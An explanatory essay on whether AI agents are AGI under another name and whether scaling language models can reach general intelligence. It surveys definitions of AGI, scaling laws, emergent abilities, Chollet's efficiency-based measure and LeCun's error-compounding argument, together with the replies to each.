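# Are AI Agents General Intelligence Under Another Name, and Can Language Models Get There?

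## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary considerably. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made AGI their stated goal. These companies now mostly sell agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Some critics say that agents are the old promise of AGI under a new label, while some investors say that agents already are AGI. Both claims draw on an older argument about whether the methods that produced today's systems can ever reach general intelligence, however much computing power they are given.

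### One fault, three kinds of system

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice for delivery, and a programmer wants to find the fault and fix it.

She could start by pasting the checkout code into a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the largest stage of training, the network goes through an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. Further training gets the model to answer questions instead of just continuing them. The model uses the code and the complaint to produce a reply, piece by piece, perhaps that line 40 adds the fee a second time and should be deleted.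 That may be right, but the model had only the pasted text to go on, and nobody has run the code. If the advice is wrong, the programmer finds out and goes back to the chatbot.

A reasoning model starts from the same kind of network and the same pretraining. Its developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. After this training, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. In this example, it might trace a made-up customer order through the code, establish that line 40 runs only once, and conclude instead that the fee doubles when a customer goes back to the basket page. The extra text requires more inference compute, the field's term for computation used while answering. The model still takes in text and produces text, and the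 programmer still makes the change herself.

An agent is a language model, now usually a reasoning model, running in a loop. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running tests. The model generates text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness executes the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent searches the files for the delivery fee, opens four of them, writes a test order that reproduces the double charge, edits the code and runs the tests. It finds that the refund page has stopped working, fixes it, and stops when all the tests pass. If the record of the work becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness condenses it and saves notes.

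In all three cases a network that predicts text produces the words, and its weights normally stay fixed while it works. The agent also works on the actual program, so a wrong guess leads to a failed test, and the next guess can take account of it. The programmer gets a repaired shop instead of advice. Once the job is over, though, the network retains nothing about this shop, and any information that remains is in the harness's notes.

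### Two readings of one slogan

Someone who calls agents "AGI repackaged" may be looking at either half of that picture.

The relabelling claim is that AGI failed to arrive and companies renamed ordinary language models to have something to sell. Appelbaum writes in a newsletter post, *From Super-Intelligence to Supercuts*, that OpenAI's great promise has "morphed into a mush" of agents and virtual computers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes the technical version of the claim. He told Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that companies are "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools." Newport reports his argument that agents run on the same models as chatbots and that those models will never deliver what the companies promised.

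On the equivalence reading, AGI has arrived in the form of agents. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, declares in its essay *2026* that "long-horizon agents", which keep working on a task for a long time, "are functionally AGI". The essay lists three ingredients, which match the three systems above: knowledge from pretraining, reasoning from inference compute, and iteration from the agent's loop. The firm's partners admit that they are investors with no standing to propose a technical definition, and that agents still fail.

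The two readings contradict each other, because relabelling requires that AGI isn't here and equivalence requires that it is. They could both be wrong, because each combines two questions: whether an agent is substantially more than a chatbot, and whether it is AGI. Marcus answers no to both, and Sequoia answers yes to both. A person can consistently think that the loop adds a real ability and that the result still falls well short of AGI. The remaining combination, that an agent is AGI but not substantially more than a chatbot, also has defenders. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already were AGI, and in September 2026 Agüera y Arcas repeated to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The slogan comes closest to being literally true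 on his view, since he thinks agents put new packaging around something that was already AGI.

Marcus and Sequoia disagree partly over what deserves the credit, since Marcus looks at the model, which is the same as before, and Sequoia looks at the finished job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), favors testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The paper concedes that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

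Some products are also simply mislabelled as agents. The research firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for the rebranding of chatbots, assistants and older automation software that have no substantial ability to act on their own. It judged only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents to be genuine, and Gartner (2026) found the practice continuing in supply-chain planning software. This mislabelling is weaker evidence for the relabelling reading than it looks, because the complaint makes sense only if real agents exist, and it doesn't settle what those real agents are.

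The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more radical objection, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. In 2024 she called AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* If she is right, neither reading holds, because AGI was never a definite thing that could arrive or fail to arrive.

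### Four meanings of "current technology"

Whether further scaling will lead to AGI is a separate question from what agents are today. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, reports that some people expect a few more years of scaling to be enough, while others think AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. The first view is the sufficiency claim. One can accept it and reject the equivalence reading by holding that agents are not AGI yet but will be. One can also accept both it and the relabelling reading, if the relabelling is only a stopgap until AGI arrives.

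The trouble is that "current technology", or "scaling", can refer to at least four things:

1. Pretraining alone, with larger networks, more text and more computation.
2. Pretraining plus reinforcement learning and inference compute, the recipe for reasoning models.
3. All of that inside a harness with tools and memory, the recipe for agents.
4. Neural networks of any kind, including designs that nobody has built yet.

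The sufficiency claim is about applying the recipe for agents to today's kind of neural network, which is what "current methods" means below. It is much stronger than the claim that some neural network will one day reach general intelligence, but weaker than the claim that pretraining alone will get a network to that point.

People easily talk past each other here because similar objections can have different targets. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast interview from December 2025, Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, said that bigger models and more data would not be enough by themselves. Marcus could agree with that. But Legg also saw no "fundamental blockers" and gave even odds of a minimal form of AGI by 2028. He was rejecting the idea that pretraining alone would be enough, whereas Marcus's remark to Newport is about language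 models as such, whatever anyone builds around them. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who spoke to Musser, objects to pretraining itself, which a better harness would not fix. He says a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less than one.

Some cases are borderline even when the four meanings are kept apart. Legg's example is continual learning, the lasting improvement from experience that the agent in the online shop lacked. He suggests that a system might first put new information into a searchable store, a sort of episodic memory, and later train it back into the underlying model. The store could be part of a harness, but repeatedly training the model on its own experience changes how it learns, which Legg describes as an algorithmic and architectural change. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is an extension of current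 methods or a fundamentally new idea, and some of the disagreement over sufficiency is only about this classification.

### What people have meant by AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

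The term "AGI" came into use through a book title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001. The term was meant to distinguish the old ambition of a thinking machine from programs that only played chess. Learning was part of the idea from early on, as the book's definition includes some self-understanding and self-control, and an ability to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Legg says he had a field of study in mind and didn't define AGI itself, which he now thinks was perhaps a mistake.

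OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, describing systems "generally smarter than humans". METR lists $100 billion in profits as another definition, a figure that comes from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, tried to bring order into this from inside Google DeepMind. They separate two axes. Generality is breadth, and a system is either narrow or general; "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is depth, measured against adults who have the relevant skill:

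- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most tasks. The scheme rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". It also shows how far apart other definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI at the Emerging level, most of the older definitions at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. So when two people dispute whether AGI has arrived, one may mean a system slightly better than an unskilled worker and the other a system that only one skilled adult in a hundred could match.

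The breadth axis is the weak point because it has only two positions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead use several levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that they did so in response to the two-position axis. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass.

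The scheme also separates autonomy from both axes, which matters more for the equivalence reading. "AI as an Agent" is a way of using a system, and it is the top level of an autonomy scale that starts with a human doing everything. People may build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool. Hours of unsupervised work therefore do not by themselves establish that an agent is general.

In the December 2025 interview, Legg defined "minimal AGI" as a system that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". His test has two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task it cannot do. Legg would call the system AGI only if the team found none. His higher level, "full AGI",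 covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new physical theories and great symphonies. Marcus thinks the minimal standard is too low. When Legg wrote on Twitter that AGI in the sense of better-than-typical human performance was not far off, Marcus accused him in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* of moving the goalposts from what the two had publicly discussed the year before.

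### One system, six verdicts

A hypothetical agent writes and repairs software better than any human programmer and does most other desk work about as well as a median professional, but it cannot learn on the job. After a year at one firm, it has no more information about the firm than it had on its first day, apart from what its harness has recorded.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides the matter |
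|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Probably not | Many operations depend on people who pick up knowledge as they go |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Arguable | It solves new problems within a job but keeps no skill from them |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | No | Equalling the median professional is not outperforming humans |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Arguable | "Competent AGI" if learning within a single job counts as learning new skills |
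| Legg's minimal AGI, 2025 | No | One typical human ability is missing, and one is enough |
| Sequoia Capital, 2026 | Yes | It can "figure things out" |

OpenAI's charter and Legg's definition both give firm grounds for saying the agent is not general intelligence, but the grounds differ. If the agent's desk work improved from median to excellent, it could satisfy the charter without ever learning anything lasting, provided that most valuable work doesn't require such learning. Extra skill alone would not satisfy Legg's definition. It would not impress the AI researcher François Chollet either, because he thinks training data can produce skill and looks instead at how efficiently a system learns. *A Definition of AGI* scores a system on ten abilities against a well-educated adult, so it would at least show the lack of lasting learning as a deficit.

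Whether the agent counts as general is hardest to settle under Morris and colleagues' definition. They call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, which counts against the agent. But they also classed the 2023 ChatGPT as general, and its weights did not change between conversations either, so they can hardly have strictly required lasting learning.

Morris and colleagues would classify a system that did only the programming, and none of the desk work, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". It would also fall far short of AGI under OpenAI's charter and Legg's test. Sequoia's essay, however, gives coding agents as its first example of AGI.

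## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws and the case that scale is enough

The claim that scale is enough originally concerned only pretraining. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models improve so regularly with size that they could use experiments on small models to forecast how well a large one would predict text. The case for scale depends on how much that forecast implies about a model's other abilities.

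### What a scaling law measures

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. The more probability the model gives to the correct tokens, the lower the loss. A loss of 0 would mean that the model was always certain and always right. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 14%.

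In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied it by the same factor, 0.95. More text and more computation had similar effects, as long as nothing else limited the model. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off at the upper end, although they noted that it must eventually do so because language is partly unpredictable.

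They also worked out how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the computation, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and given it only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was the wrong split. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models with schedules matched to the length of each run, and found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. They summarised the results in a formula:

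loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since many sentences have several reasonable continuations.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from using a network of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

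The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so splitting a tenfold increase in computation evenly between N and D multiplies each by the square root of 10, about 3.16. The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same figures as Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' test model.

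| Part of the loss | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the computation lowers the total loss by less than 4%. Training can reduce only the part above E, which falls by 29%, and halving that part takes about a hundred times the computation. So progress is dependable, but each further reduction of the same size takes more computation than the last.

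The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original paper had rounded its constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. With the new constants (unrounded), the two losses in the table become about 1.97 and 1.92. The floor is higher, and the gain from ten times the computation is smaller. The advice about splitting a budget still holds, and the new constants match it better. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla had used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

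That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now go far past it, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. The formula is also less reliable for forecasting loss than for deciding how to split a budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the run being predicted gets larger relative to the runs used to fit it.

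### From lower loss to general ability

None of this mentions intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen made the connection in an essay that he first published in May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People write about a world that contains causes, physical objects and other people's motives, so their text carries information about all of these.
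2. A model in training picks up the easy patterns first. Letter frequencies alone cut the error from 8 bits per character to about 5, and spelling and common word pairings cut it further.
3. Once the easy patterns are used up, most of the remaining errors concern meaning. To predict whether ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or "freeze", it helps to have some model of freezers.
4. People can predict English text to within about 0.7 bits per character. A model that matched them on every text would also match them on exam answers, arguments and instructions, and it is hard to see how it could do that without understanding.
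5. Loss keeps falling as models grow, so sufficiently large models should get there.

He calls his conclusion the "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. He contrasts it with a weaker view, which he attributes to DeepMind, that AGI requires people to invent the right algorithms one at a time, and that scale then makes each of them powerful.

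The first three steps are plausible, and the fourth is hard to deny if one takes "every text" literally. The fifth is weaker because a scaling law predicts the average loss, not which errors will disappear. In Branwen's own example, one model always gets the pronoun right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", and another guesses between "he" and "she". Their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model could reduce its loss as much by memorising more place names and football scores. One of Branwen's reasons for doubt is that the network might keep absorbing facts this way without ever learning to reason. He also worried that the necessary text might not exist, and the limited supply of text did later become a practical problem.

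Kaplan and colleagues were also careful not to assume that a lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks. They wrote that this would be important to investigate, and that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in ability.

Some evidence soon appeared that a lower loss does lead to better performance, at least on average. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but it was a quarter of the size, was trained on more than four times as much text and reached a lower loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Four worse results out of 57 could be chance, but a higher average doesn't guarantee improvement in any particular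 ability.

The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that a result about the limit doesn't show when a model will be close enough to it. According to the post, enthusiasts' real reason for expecting the next affordable model to be much smarter was that GPT-3 had been much smarter than GPT-2.

Even that step is hard to infer from the loss. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he gave GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in natural units. In the same units, the loss fell by only about a quarter. So a modest fall in loss accompanied a large change in behaviour, and nobody had a rule for predicting the change in behaviour from the fall in loss. Branwen asked what still larger models would learn and answered "I don't know", adding that he wasn't aware of anyone who did.

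### Learning a task from the prompt

Few-shot learning was the change in behaviour that impressed him. A user might type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would supply the French. It identified the task from the examples in the prompt alone, without further training or any change to its weights.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. On some tasks, GPT-3 performed nearly as well as systems trained specifically for them. Brown and colleagues also reported tasks on which it still struggled, and others where the results were doubtful because it had trained on so much of the web.

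GPT-3's few-shot learning supported the case for scale. Earlier language systems mostly needed a separate round of training for each task, and the ability to do without one is close to what people mean by "general". GPT-3 had no special mechanism built in for this. GPT-2, which had a similar design but was less than a hundredth of the size, was much worse at picking up new tasks from examples in the prompt. However, the learning lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt, which is the same limitation that the agent in the online shop had.

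### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If an ability can be missing from small models and present in large ones, its absence isn't good evidence of a permanent limit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases and defines an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". GPT-3 models almost completely failed a test of mainly three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, when they scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step didn't help until the model had about 100 billion parameters.

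Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that its design was at fault, perhaps because it read text only from left to right, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a larger model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that redesign.

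Wei and colleagues call the tasks that models still fail "prime candidates for future emergence", but on that reasoning no failure could count against scale. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models performed at chance level on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and the paper offered no way to predict which of those tasks larger models would learn to do. The thresholds also varied between models. On MMLU, Chinchilla got well above chance with 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher needed 280 billion.

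In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score a test can produce the sudden jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and its errors are independent. It will get the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it will get 33% of whole answers right, and at 95% per digit, 77%. Someone who marks only whole answers will see almost no progress and then a steep rise, even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the threshold disappears when researchers give partial credit and include some easier sums.

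Wei and colleagues had already found part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answers rose with size while the models' scores stayed near chance. They thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise sharply.

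The reply is convincing for tasks like long addition, but the word "mirage" overstates what it shows. A person who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five, so usefulness does jump even if skill improves gradually. The same multiplication applies to any job with many steps that must all succeed. A system that is 99% reliable on each step finishes a hundred steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes them 90% of the time. Small gains in a model can therefore make a large difference to an agent. The reply does undermine the hope that scale will suddenly produce an ability that smaller models show no trace of on any measure.

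### The first claims that AGI had arrived

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about early experiments with GPT-4. They gave the model unusual problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, including drawing a unicorn by writing graphics code. They concluded that it was reasonable to see GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

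The breadth of the tests was useful, but the method was weak. The researchers chose the problems and mostly judged the answers themselves, and they acknowledged that their approach was informal. They used a version of GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't run, so nobody else could repeat the experiments. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, which made it difficult to check whether problems that looked new had appeared in it. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The paper was better evidence that GPT-4 could do surprising things than that it could do them reliably.

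Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in an October 2023 essay that declared that year's models to be AGI. They based their case on five kinds of generality: the models could discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, work with images or sound as well as text (in the case of several models), use dozens of languages, and take on a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the last ability special weight because it extends a model's range to anything a user can describe, including tasks its designers never thought of.

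They acknowledge that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compare the models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for general purposes. People now recognise it as the first machine of its kind, and they expect people decades from now to recognise the models of 2023 as the first AGI. To critics who insist that real intelligence must use explicit symbols, they reply that passing a well-made test should be enough, however the system works inside.

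They write of a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence, but later draw on Schaeffer's argument to say that general intelligence is continuous. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about breadth and the second about skill. On that reading, models became general when they stopped being limited to preset tasks, and they have improved gradually since.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied within about a week and placed the essay in a line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't address the ENIAC comparison, which has a more specific weakness. Later computers could improve on ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability while keeping its basic generality. The sufficiency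 claim is that language models can reach human ability by improving in the same way, so using the comparison to prove it is circular.

In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim to Musser, who explains it by treating breadth and skill as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, which makes humans an awkward case for this idea. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are different because, as Musser explains it, their linguistic and reasoning abilities don't separate cleanly, and they can now call on other programs where they are weak.

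Goertzel was less impressed after using GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just released. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is fairly high praise, and Agüera y Arcas could accept that the model lacks a creative spark without changing his mind, because his claim is about breadth rather than skill. But that focus on breadth also makes his claim less informative than it sounds. If the models of 2023 were already AGI, pretraining at scale was enough to produce it, and whether current methods can match what people do is still open.

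## Arguments since 2019 that text prediction cannot yield general intelligence

Some critics of language models accept the scaling laws but argue that something about predicting text rules out general intelligence, so lowering the loss further could not produce it. This is an ambitious argument because it has to hold for every future model trained the same way, as well as for the ones its author has seen fail.

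### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet's argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) predates GPT-3 by just over half a year. It has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the process by which a system acquires skills. Skill at a particular task is only the output of that process.
2. Developers can buy as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, by programming in the relevant knowledge or supplying enough training data.
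3. A high score on a familiar task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests Chollet designed, accordingly defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do. Chollet also gave a formula. Without its weights for different tasks and training courses, it comes to roughly this:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

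- Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it gets from practice.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system could not have taken over from its practice problems.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard. One needs 10 units of priors and experience and the other needs 1,000, so the first scores a hundred times higher. A third program has practised on the exact hands used in the test. Its generalisation difficulty is 0, so it gets no credit, however well it plays. A language model that passes a bar exam after reading thousands of old bar exam questions is somewhere between the second and third programs.

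One can reject the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. Under OpenAI's charter, how efficiently a system learned its job makes no difference to whether it counts as AGI.

It is also unclear how to count pretraining. GPT-3 learned new tasks from a handful of examples, which looks very efficient if only the prompt counts as experience, but very inefficient if the 300 billion tokens of pretraining count too. People also start with a lot they didn't learn for the task, some of it from evolution. Chollet tried to control for this prior knowledge in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles draw only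 on things people know from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. A later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs in an environment it has never seen. This makes people and machines easy to compare, but it doesn't count pretraining at all.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the concern that such tests may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That figure compares costs, so it isn't quite the efficiency Chollet meant, but it does confirm that a score alone may not show the resources used to reach it.

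Chollet's argument is a good reason to discount exam results, but it doesn't establish that language models lack intelligence in his sense. Poor evidence of intelligence doesn't show that it is absent, and his formula doesn't rule out a network trained on text becoming an efficient learner.

### Whether errors must pile up

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, has a more direct argument. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

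P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.001 chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concludes that better training can lower the error rate but can't remove the problem.

The algebra is right, and the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* explicitly assumes independent errors. Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

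The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token, as before, but has a 10% chance per token of getting back. It will be on track about 99% of the time, whether it has written a thousand tokens or a million. Gwern Branwen pointed out in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

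LeCun could answer that a repairable mistake never took the answer outside the correct set. The formula then holds, but e becomes the rate at which the model makes mistakes that it will never fix, and we can infer little about that rate from how often it makes mistakes overall. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment of how reliability declines with length, has the same problem. It assumes that adding more text never brings a wrong answer closer to a right one. This is reasonable for a contract that somebody will read word by word, but not for pages of rough working where only the last line counts.

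Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, and argue that reliability depends on these few. But concentrating the same number of errors in fewer tokens barely changes the chance of a correct answer. LeCun's example has an average of one error per 1,000 tokens. If the errors always fall among 90 important tokens, each of those has an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance of a correct answer is still 37%. The decay slows only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with a share that stays near 9%, because the number of important tokens would then grow in proportion to the text.

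In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

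Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models had the same problem. So errors weren't independent, and this made accuracy worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But reasoning models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for being right instead of for continuing the pattern. In a version where the model had to add up everything in one go, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. By LeCun's formula, that is about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

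A harness can push the rate down further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out overlong or badly formatted answers, which tended to be wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the chance that the right one wins by k votes is

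1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system has a 99.9% chance of finishing a million moves without an error. With only one answer per move, it would have practically no chance. When it was run, the system finished without an error.

The researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt and divided the task into moves themselves, so the experiment tested careful execution rather than whether a model could work out what to do. Voting also can't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Still, engineers have long built reliable computers and networks from parts that sometimes fail, and the experiment shows that this approach can work with language models.

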